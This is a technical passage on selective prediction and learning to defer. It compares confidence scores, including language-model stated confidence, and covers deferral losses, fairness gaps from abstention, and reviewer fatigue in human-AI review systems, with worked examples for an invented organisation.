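Ensembles take more computation than a single network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, attributes much of their apparent advantage to the extra training and recommends comparing methods that use equal computation. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that takes less computation, runs one network many times with parts of it randomly switched off and treats disagreement among the runs as uncertainty. Geifman and El-Yaniv found it no better than the top probability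 on small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set, its error rate was above 20% at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for the top probability.

A developer can also train a separate rejector, a part of the model that learns which cases to refuse. The evidence is mixed on whether this works better than using the top probability, which is the probability the model gives its most likely answer. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites a finding that the top probability remains a strong indicator of which cases to refuse, even in models trained with a rejector. It also describes an approach that trains the rejector and then ignores it when deciding which cases to answer. An organisation should therefore use a new rejector only if it performs better than the top probability on the organisation's own data.

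With a language model, a developer can also use the probability the model assigned to its answer (token probability), how often its answers agree over several tries, or the confidence it states when asked. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares these scores on four text-classification datasets with the model Qwen3-32B. In the results table, AUROC is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUARC is accuracy averaged over every possible rejection rate. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and cost is relative to asking for the answer alone.

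| Score | AUROC | AUARC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.652 | 0.223 | 1.0× |
| Agreement across four samples | 0.573 | 0.683 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.678 | 0.734 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

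None of these scores is good, as the best AUROC in the study was only 0.69. The random numbers have the lowest calibration error in this table but are useless for choosing cases, so a low calibration error alone is a poor reason to pick a score.

Stated confidence also takes very few values. On one dataset the model used only eight, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting 23.6% of cases gave 97.9% accuracy, but the next threshold, which reached 98%, rejected 39.7%. Weighting the stated digits by their token probabilities produced hundreds of distinct values and reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%, though this works only if the provider supplies those probabilities. Agreement across four samples also takes few values. When all four agree, the score is at its maximum, so it can't separate a case with a 0.1% chance of being positive from one with a 2% chance.

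Comparisons can also be distorted when a score has few distinct values. Agreement ranked first of five scores when the researchers drew straight lines between the available thresholds, but last when they counted only thresholds that a user could choose. This may partly explain why published studies disagree about which score is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies, some favouring stated confidence, some token probability and some agreement, and reports that the best score can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the best selective accuracy for its own agreement-based method.

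For strict thresholds, the evidence favours token probabilities. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models that detect unsafe text and invented facts, allowing them only 1% false alarms. On several datasets, detectors using stated confidence caught nothing, while token probabilities stayed usable. When closing negatives, the limit is on misses instead of false alarms, but the threshold still depends on the extreme end of the scores, where eight values are far too few.

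Most of these comparisons count every error equally, and Rabanser and Papernot say their analysis doesn't cover unequal costs. At the invented organisation, a model that called every case negative would be 99% accurate. Its developers should start with the model's probability of a positive, try an ensemble if they have the computing resources, and compare the two by how many positives each would close at 50% and 70% coverage.

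### Where confidence fails

Small calibration errors matter a lot when the threshold is near 0.11%. Suppose 0.3% of the cases that score 0.1% are really positive. The expected loss is 3 reviews for closing one and 1.3 for deferring it, but Chow's rule closes it because its score is below the threshold. A calibration error averaged over all cases would count this as a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which looks excellent. There may also be too little labelled data to detect the error. If 2 of 2,000 labelled cases in a score band are positive, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36%.

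Unfamiliar cases are more dangerous because a model can be confident about something unlike anything in its training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and a cancer-detection model on slides from a different hospital system. In both tests, the models fell further short of ordering cases perfectly, and as the corruption got worse, abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. According to the survey of uncertainty methods, good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model behaves on changed data.

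Ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), ordinary ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single network, dropout or a kind of ensemble that needs less computation. But on the most heavily corrupted photographs they were only 57.5% accurate, and their confidence was wrong by about 21 percentage points on average. Language models have the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a score combining agreement with stated confidence had a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Training the model to state its confidence better reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice that on familiar ones.

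*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard detectors for unfamiliar inputs measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. An organisation can usefully add simple rules that defer every case from a new scanner, a new claim type or a country with little past data, whatever the score, as Canada's visa system does with complex applications.

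### Gaps between groups

Abstaining can also make a model less fair by widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of images and text on which models had learned misleading shortcuts. As the models answered fewer cases, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy for the weakest group both rose and fell on three datasets, and it fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the weakest group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the models answered only half the cases, while the next weakest group's rose from 77% to 95%.

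One of the datasets shows how this could harm patients. Its models looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed. If the invented organisation read such scans, those patients would tend to get low scores and the model would close their cases.

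This happens because the weakest groups contained many confident errors, which a confidence threshold does not catch. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining improved results for every group when models were trained to perform about equally well across groups. This training requires group labels, which developers may not have.

More recent studies mostly support the warning. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), abstaining on uncertain cases made income predictions more accurate overall, but the false-negative rates of white men and black women still differed by 0.4. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstention puts people on two different tracks. That study examines design (b), in which a person still decides every case, whereas in design (a) the model decides the cases on one track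 without a person.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found smaller differences in models that predict how pupils will answer questions. When the model abstained on 20% of cases overall, its abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender group, 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older pupils. The study attributes the higher rate for older pupils to the difficulty of their cases. But two groups can have equal abstention rates even if the model makes many more errors on the predictions it gives for one of them.

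Suppose 700 of the invented organisation's 7,000 closed cases come from one group, and that group has 4 of the 7 missed positives. Its closed-case miss rate is 0.57%, twelve times the 0.05% for everyone else. Separate thresholds for each group could narrow the gap, but each threshold would need its own labelled cases to support it. Even if the organisation labelled 700 closed cases from the group and found no positives, it could only be 95% confident that the group's miss rate was below about 0.43%. For a small group, the organisation may have to defer every case until it has collected more labels.

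## Train the model to defer where people do better

All the scores in the previous section measure how sure the model is. They take no account of the reviewer, so a threshold on any of them can send people the wrong cases. Take a stream of cases that falls into two equal groups:

| | Model's accuracy | Reviewers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% |
| Group B | 90% | 98% |

The model alone gets 85% of cases right, and reviewers alone get 79%. The organisation has enough reviewers for half the cases. A confidence threshold sends them group A, because the model is less sure of those cases. The system then gets 75% right, which is worse than either the model or the reviewers alone. If reviewers take group B instead, the system gets 89% right.

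The threshold fails because reviewers are much worse at group A than at group B. Group A might be scans in which the signs of disease are too faint for the eye, and group B might be patients whose history the reviewer can read and the model can't. Better calibration would not help, because the model's confidence is already correct in both groups.

### One loss for the model and the reviewer

In learning to defer, developers train two functions. The classifier f gives an answer f(x) to each case x. The rejector r decides who answers, with r(x) = 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if the model settles it. Let m be the reviewer's answer and y the truth. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, measure the whole system with a single loss:

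L(f, r) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} × (1 − r(x)) + 1{m ≠ y} × r(x) ]

Here 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it decides, and the second counts the reviewer's errors on deferred cases. Replacing the reviewer's errors with a fixed penalty c for each deferred case gives the problem that Chow solved.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the model gives its most probable answer and defers whenever

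P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x)

The left side is the chance that the reviewer gets a case like x right, and the right side is the model's top probability. In group B, the reviewer's 98% is above the model's 90%, so the case goes to the reviewer. In group A, the reviewer's 60% is below the model's 80%, so the case stays with the model.

This rule treats all errors alike, which would be a serious mistake at the invented organisation. About 3 of every 100 cases in its deferred pile are positive, so a model that closed all 100 as negative would make about 3 errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of positives but wrongly flag 5% of negatives would make about 5 errors, nearly all of them false alarms. The rule would therefore have the model close all 100 cases and miss all 3 positives.

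Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows a different cost for each kind of error. If a missed positive costs as much as 1,000 reviews, as assumed earlier, closing those 100 cases costs as much as 3,000 reviews. Deferring them costs 400, of which 100 is for the reviews and 300 is for the positives that reviewers miss. Even if each false alarm cost as much as 10 reviews, the total would be only about 450.

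The cost calculation also shows what learning to defer adds to a single threshold. The earlier cut-off of 0.11% was based on reviewers missing 10% of positives on every kind of scan. If they instead miss none on chest scans and half on wrist scans, the cut-offs become 0.10% for chests and 0.20% for wrists. A scan with a 0.15% risk should then go to a reviewer if it shows a chest and stay with the model if it shows a wrist.

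### The extra "defer" class

Developers can't easily train a network on this loss directly because it only counts errors. A small change to the network usually leaves the loss the same, so it doesn't show which changes would improve the network. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier. A network that chooses among K answers produces K scores, and they add one more score for "defer", written ⊥. A softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, gives each answer k a share p_k and deferral a share p_⊥. The loss on one case is

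−log p_y − 1{m = y} × log p_⊥

The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier. It is small when the true answer y has a large share, and it applies to every case, including those a reviewer would handle. The second term is small when deferral has a large share, and it applies only if the reviewer got the case right. Otherwise, any share that goes to deferral only takes away from the true answer, so the network learns not to defer cases like that one. After training, it defers a case if p_⊥ is at least as large as every p_k.

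When the reviewer is right, the two terms compete, because the shares must add up to 1. Averaged over many similar cases, the loss puts a weight of P(y | x) on each answer and a weight of P(m = y | x) on deferral, and it is lowest when the shares are proportional to those weights. If the two-group example has two possible answers, the shares come out like this:

| | Likelier answer | Other answer | Defer | Who decides |
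|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, weights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | |
| Group A, shares | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | Model |
| Group B, weights | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | |
| Group B, shares | 0.455 | 0.051 | 0.495 | Reviewer |

Dividing all the weights by the same total doesn't change which is largest, so minimising the surrogate leads to the optimal rule. Researchers call this property consistency. It assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function, and much of the later work deals with limited data and less flexible networks.

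Training requires the reviewer's answer to each case and a correct answer from another source. If an organisation treats its reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, reviewers will appear to be right every time and the network will learn to defer everything. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chest X-ray labelled by three or more radiologists, with the reviewer's answer coming from another radiologist who had no part in the label.

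Reviewers' answers are expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag also tried using fewer. They took small photographs in ten classes and simulated an average annotator from many people's labels. They used those labels for only 5,000 images, trained a model on them to predict where the annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, against 95.2% for the annotator alone. An older method, which trains a classifier without considering the annotator and then compares confidence in each, reached 95.1%.

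Training the classifier and rejector together also lets the classifier specialise. In simulations with simple linear models, Mozannar and Sontag added a weight that controls how much training emphasises cases the reviewer gets right. With the weight at zero, so that training ignored those cases, the system beat the method of comparing confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average over 200 trials. With full weight, the only setting for which consistency holds, it only matched that method.

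Specialising has a drawback that accuracy figures don't show. The classifier may be poor on the cases it normally defers, because it was trained on the assumption that a person would take them. If the organisation later loses reviewers and lets the classifier decide more cases, the added cases will be the ones it handles worst.

### Repairs to the loss

The softmax loss also gives an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, p_⊥ / (1 − p_⊥), which in group B is 0.495 / 0.505, or 98%. However, the formula gives an accuracy above 100% whenever p_⊥ is above one half, and nothing in the training prevents that.

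Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated a reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photographs and 20% on five others. A model trained with an earlier softmax loss estimated the chance that the reviewer was right at above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those estimates capped at 100%, the calibration error was 7.6%. Their one-vs-all loss trains a separate yes-or-no predictor for each answer and another for whether the reviewer is right, so every estimate stays between 0 and 100%. It cut the calibration error to 3.0% and was at least as accurate.

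An organisation that assigns costs to errors needs these probabilities to be accurate. But Verma and Nalisnick acknowledge that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or classes are very uneven, and only one case in 100 is positive at the invented organisation.

Reviews also cost money when the reviewer is right. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains that with a fixed cost c per deferral, the best system defers only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the model's by at least c. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan et al., 2022) found that building this cost into the softmax loss can make the classifier worse, because the loss then gives partial credit to wrong answers.

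If the reviewer gets a case wrong, its true answer is certain, and the deferral cost is 0.1, their formula lowers the best share for the true answer from 100% to 92% when there are two possible answers. When there are 100, it lowers that share to 10%, with 0.9% for each wrong answer. A network trained on limited data can easily confuse shares that are so close together. The risk is lower for an organisation that only sorts cases into positive and negative.

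Narasimhan and colleagues train the classifier with no deferral cost and add the cost afterwards. One of their methods estimates how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be wrong, and defers if the model's chance of error is at least the reviewer's plus the deferral cost, c. The organisation can then change c without retraining. Their other method freezes the classifier and trains only the rejector. They tested both on photographs, with a specialist model standing in for the human expert. The methods beat earlier loss functions at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Errors in the original classifier carry over into the final system.

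This approach suits an organisation that has bought a model and can't retrain it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a fixed classifier, which is to defer if the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c.

Mozannar and Sontag's guarantee also gives little assurance for small models. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues simulated data on which a linear classifier and rejector could form a perfect system, but five of the six earlier methods they tested reached only 87% to 92% accuracy. The sixth, the loss of Madras and colleagues, reached 99%, but in Mozannar and Sontag's tests on photographs, a model trained with it had learned never to defer.

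Mozannar and colleagues also proved that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee finding a linear pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect pair exists. They therefore offer an exact search that minimises the number of errors directly and can limit the share of deferred cases or the differences between groups. It works only for moderately sized problems.

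For larger problems, the paper proposes a new surrogate that puts p_y and p_⊥ inside one logarithm, so that when the reviewer is right, the network is not penalized for deferring instead of learning the answer. On 1,000 simulated cases where the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%, the exact search reached 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

### Whether it beats a plain threshold

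On real data the advantage mostly disappears. Mozannar and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks with human answers, and measured how often the combined system was right (in %):

| Task | Plain confidence threshold | Comparing confidences | Softmax | One-vs-all | New surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Small photographs | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
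| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Noisy photographs, level 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Noisy photographs, level 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

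The plain threshold had the best result on four of the nine tasks. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first because it often beats a plain threshold, but in their results the threshold beat it on six tasks. Many of the gaps are under one percentage point, and the noisy photographs come from a set of only 1,200 images, so I wouldn't rank the methods on this evidence.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) offers a likely explanation, from a study of models that pass cases to other models. A learned rule can improve on a confidence threshold only if it can predict where the second decider will be wrong. If those errors look random, the rule does little more than apply a confidence threshold. An organisation should therefore check whether its reviewers are much better at some kinds of case than others before it pays for a learned rule. The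 methods above also assume that a reviewer is equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops that assumption.

Learning to defer can also make outcomes less fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer of tweets who was 90% accurate for every author. They measured the gap in false accusations of offensive language between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the reviewer, but 0.449 when they combined the two by comparing confidences. An organisation therefore has to measure such gaps on the whole system.

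With several reviewers, developers can add a "defer" class for each one and send the case to the reviewer whose class scores highest. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that, like the single-expert versions, extensions of the earlier losses to several experts may fail to find a perfect system within a limited class of models, even if one exists. *When More Experts Hurt* argues that underfitting is inherent in deferring to several experts.

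This may be because each answer's share shrinks as reviewers are added. If 20 reviewers are each right 90% of the time on a case, the weights on deferral add up to 18, and an answer that is 95% certain gets a share of only 0.95 / 19, or 5%. The shares of right and wrong answers are then close together, which makes them hard for the network to separate. Grouping reviewers with similar strengths would reduce the number of classes and give the organisation more data on each.

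### CoDoC: adding deferral to a medical model

Most of these experiments used simulated reviewers or paid crowdworkers labelling photographs. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) tested deferral on medical screening with a system called CoDoC, which leaves the existing diagnostic model unchanged and doesn't use the images. CoDoC compares the model's scores and the clinicians' decisions on past cases with the true diagnoses to learn at which scores clinicians were right more often than the model. New cases with those scores go to clinicians, and the model's result is used for the rest.

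On mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual practice, in which two people read each scan and the programme arbitrates if they disagree. It did so at the same rate of missed cancers and with 66% less work for clinicians. The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis. With three of them, it gave 5% to 15% fewer false positives than the model alone or the clinicians alone, at the same rate of missed cases.

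The clinicians' decisions were retrospective, so these results simulate design (a) with records from clinics where people read the scans. The result for closed cases is firmer because the model's score doesn't depend on who else reads the scan, although a cancer that everyone missed at the time counts only if a doctor diagnosed it later. The result for deferred cases assumes that clinicians would read a smaller, harder set of scans exactly as they read those scans among all the others, which nobody in the study had to do. The 66% also counts readings that CoDoC would have made unnecessary, and no clinic has shown that it saves that much.

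CoDoC would handle the two-group example well, since the model's confidence differs between the groups and the records would show that reviewers do better where confidence is higher. It would do worse on the chest and wrist scans, because it treats all cases with the same score alike. An organisation could fit a separate rule for each type of scan if it had enough past positives of each.

### What deferral leaves out

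Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that deferral fails to combine the model's information with the reviewer's, because it leaves each case to one or the other. In their example, a case has two features, each 0 or 1, and each of the four combinations has its own correct answer. The model has only one feature, such as a patient's vital signs, and the clinician has only the other, such as what the patient has told her. Each can narrow the four answers to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. However a deferral rule divides the cases, the system is still right only half the time, whereas a decision that used both features would always be right.

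The rule given above is therefore optimal only among rules that assign each case to either the model or a person. Pugnana and colleagues propose "learning to ask", in which a second model makes the final decision from both the case and the clinician's input. The system requests that input for the cases with the largest predicted improvement, up to a fixed share of all cases.

Their own results are much weaker than the example. They tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. When the simulated clinician gave only a verdict of healthy or not, learning to ask did no better than deferral, and both barely beat the clinician alone. When the system instead received the proportion of physicians who reported each of four conditions, it beat deferral by up to about 5%, but only while requesting physician input on about 90% of cases. It beat both the clinician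 alone and the model alone only when it requested input on at least 95% of cases, which saves little labour. The comparison also favoured learning to ask, because the proportions pooled several physicians' opinions while deferral received one simulated verdict.

Supporters of deferral reply that combining the two opinions creates new errors. Mozannar and colleagues cite studies in which people relied too much on a model's second opinion when it was wrong, and argue that such teams rarely do better than the person or the model alone. This is a good argument against showing reviewers the model's answer, but it doesn't apply to learning to ask, where the clinician gives an opinion first and software combines it with the model's. The harder problem with learning to ask is responsibility, because the model makes the final decision and the clinician only contributes to it. That contribution might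 not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The invented organisation could recover some of the lost information without showing reviewers the score or taking the decision away from them. Suppose again that reviewers catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives, and that their errors don't depend on the model's score. When a reviewer decides that a case is negative, the chance that it is really positive is about 0.2% if the model scored it 2%, but 6.6% if the model scored it 40%. Plain deferral treats both decisions as final. The organisation could instead send the second case to another reviewer, who decides without seeing the score or the earlier verdict.

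## Estimate how accurate the reviewers are and how that changes

The deferral rules in the previous section all need an estimate of how often reviewers are right, which developers usually take from past decisions. Tailor, Patra and colleagues warn in *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) that if the expert who made those decisions later behaves differently, the system will "break" and give people cases that the model would handle better, or give the model cases that people would handle better.

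Those past decisions usually come from a time when people saw every case and no model sorted them. Using them to predict how reviewers will do after launch assumes that four things make no difference:

- **Time.** Reviewers are as accurate late in a shift, or next year, as their average in the records.
- **Workload.** They are as accurate on their 150th case of the day as on their 15th.
- **Mix of cases.** They do as well on a queue of hard cases, 3.1% of them positive, as on a stream of mostly easy ones with 1% positive.
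- **Knowing about the deferral.** They decide the same way whether or not they know that a model has passed the case to them.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose reviewers at the invented organisation caught 90% of positives when they read all 10,000 cases, so they found 90 of the 100. Now the model closes 7,000 cases, including seven positives, and the other 93 positives reach the reviewers. If the reviewers still catch 90%, they find 83.7. The organisation then misses 16.3 positives a week instead of 10, because the model closes 7 and the reviewers overlook 9.3.

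To find 90 again, reviewers have to catch 90 of the 93, or 96.8%. That means cutting their own misses from 9.3 a week to 3. In general, the break-even rate is the old catch rate divided by the share of positives that still reach reviewers. The table uses the coverage levels from the earlier risk-coverage example:

| Old catch rate | 50% coverage (3 positives closed) | 70% coverage (7 closed) | 80% coverage (14 closed) |
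|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.5% | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 96.8% | Impossible |
| 95% | 97.9% | Impossible | Impossible |

The better the reviewers were, the harder it is to make up for the positives that the model closes. At 70% coverage, a team that used to catch more than 93% of positives can't catch as many as before.

Deferral reduces false alarms, though it adds misses. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the negatives they see, they now raise 145 false alarms a week, down from 495. They could wrongly flag up to 17% of the deferred negatives before the total exceeded 495. Fewer false alarms may justify some extra misses, but the organisation should make that choice knowingly. If it counts one missed positive as equal to 1,000 reviews, the 6.3 extra misses offset 6,300 of the 7,000 reviews saved.

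The figure of 83.7 also assumes that reviewers were as accurate on the seven positives the model now closes as on the other 93. If those seven were so faint that reviewers missed them all, reviewers were already catching 90 of the other 93, and closing the seven loses nothing. If reviewers caught all seven, they were catching only 83 of the other 93, and the total falls from 90 to 83.

Before launch, an organisation can run the model over old cases and measure the reviewers' accuracy on those it would have deferred at the planned threshold. This accounts for some of the change in the mix of cases, but it doesn't show how reviewers will behave when they see only hard cases, and it counts only positives that somebody eventually found.

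### How much accuracy changes in practice

As evidence that reviewers' accuracy drifts, Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon. If specificity fell that much on the invented organisation's 2,907 deferred negatives, reviewers would raise about 320 more false alarms a week.

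The other results don't look much like steady fatigue. Specificity rose back to 81.39% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, then fell to 73.95% between 4 and 6. The radiologists' ability to find cancers didn't change significantly with the time of day. The data appear to include one reading session per radiologist, so the early and late figures would come from different people. A third of the cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening.

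Other studies find smaller or less consistent effects. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) reported that less-experienced radiologists recalled more women for further imaging when they read three-dimensional mammograms later in the day, but found no evidence of a rise among those with more than five years' experience. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that 26 radiologists reading 35,004 scans gave slightly higher suspicion scores later in the day, with a rise of about 0.005 points an hour on a five-point scale.

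The largest of these studies used data from real screening in England, where people read every case. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed 360 specialists' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers caught didn't fall. The share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In one arm of the trial, two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell through the session for both, so the order of the cases doesn't explain the drop.

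One interpretation is that readers become less willing to recall anyone as a session goes on, which in England reduced false recalls without reducing the number of cancers found. In Norway's programme, it may have led readers to miss some cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study there in which false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases of a batch, while cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or 5%. They caution that the radiologists might have put difficult cases aside for later. If the invented organisation's reviewers found 5% fewer positives, their weekly total would drop from 83.7 to 79.5.

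The English readers set their own pace, chose their own breaks and saw mostly easy cases, so their results can't show how accurate people will be on 200 difficult cases in a row. The results still suggest that an organisation shouldn't assume its reviewers get steadily worse through a session. How tired reviewers feel is also a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. In *Take a break*, a study of two-hour mammogram sessions, radiologists who had a break were less fatigued but not significantly more accurate.

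### Deferral rules that follow the reviewer through a session

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make accuracy depend on how many cases the reviewer has already decided. Their method, FALCON, uses a curve with a warm-up followed by a decline. Let n be the number of cases decided so far, a the number at which the reviewer peaks, and b the midpoint of the decline. Accuracy is then:

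Up to case a: start + (peak − start) × (n / a)²

After case a: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − b)))

The constant k sets how steep the decline is. With one of their example settings and a session of 200 cases, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after 5 cases and is still 94% after 50. It then drops to about 73% after 100 cases and 51% after 150.

Only deferred cases add to n, by one each. Deferring a case now makes the reviewer a little worse on later ones, so the system has to plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices in which each choice affects the next and the total has limits. For each case, the system uses the input and n to choose between the model and the reviewer. It scores a point if the answer is right, and it has to keep the number of deferrals between two limits. It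 trains on simulated sessions, with a penalty that rises whenever it breaks a limit. To have the model settle about 40% of cases, they set the limits at 55% and 65% deferred.

They also built a benchmark, FA-L2D, from four sets of images and simulated reviewers who tire at different rates. The scores below are accuracy averaged over every level of coverage, in %:

| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
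|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue slides | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Mouse bone images | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |

FALCON's gain depends on how fast the reviewer tires. On the 100-class photographs, with every method trained on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the reviewer barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. In the rapid setting, the reviewer's accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, a far steeper drop than any in the English screening data.

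One test simulated a reviewer using a curve from real radiologists. Their rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test involved no real reviewers. They also acknowledge that FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, which is doubtful when the model has filled the queue with hard cases.

Mou and colleagues' method, Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), keeps Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule but lets the reviewer's chance of being right change over time, without assuming a particular curve. One version learns a separate "defer" score for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and its input includes whether the reviewer was right on the last case with a known result. In use, the system can get that result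 only for deferred cases that somebody later checks.

Mou and colleagues tested this on small photographs, with simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The recurrent version was right 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% for ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. The gains were 0.9 to 1.4 points on posts containing hate speech, with invented drift curves.

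Most of the gain on the photographs came from the pattern over time that the network learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a reviewer had an unexpected lapse, adding 0.58 points for one annotator whose accuracy temporarily fell by 15 points. An organisation whose reviewers follow a regular daily pattern might therefore get most of the benefit by using only the time of day.

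However, these experiments may exaggerate how much reviewers drift. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators in the data lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. Mou and colleagues chose the three annotators for their experiments from those 18, and one of the three had failed the attention checks.

Their chest X-ray test has a similar problem. They took the daily pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, and the range of accuracy from three radiologists who had read scans from the same X-ray collection. Within that range, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they multiplied the swings within a day by six for one group and three for another. EDA-L2D then raised the average AUROC, here the chance that a positive scan scores higher than a negative one, from 0.79 to 0.84 in the first group. They call this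 a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

Even real fatigue would barely change the invented organisation's threshold. With the earlier costs, the cut-off of 0.11% would rise only to 0.13% if reviewers caught 78% of positives and to 0.15% if they caught 66%. For almost every deferred case, review by a tired person is still better than no review. It would be better still to hold the case until the next morning or give it to a colleague, but FALCON and EDA-L2D only choose between the model and the same reviewer at that moment.

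Both methods also close more cases when they estimate that the reviewer is tiring. In design (a), a guess about the reviewer's fatigue therefore increases the number of unseen cases late in the day, and a miss rate that the organisation certified at one fixed threshold no longer applies. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that has nearly stopped deferring to someone can't detect when that person recovers. They suggest occasionally deferring cases to that person to check.

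### When the reviewers themselves change

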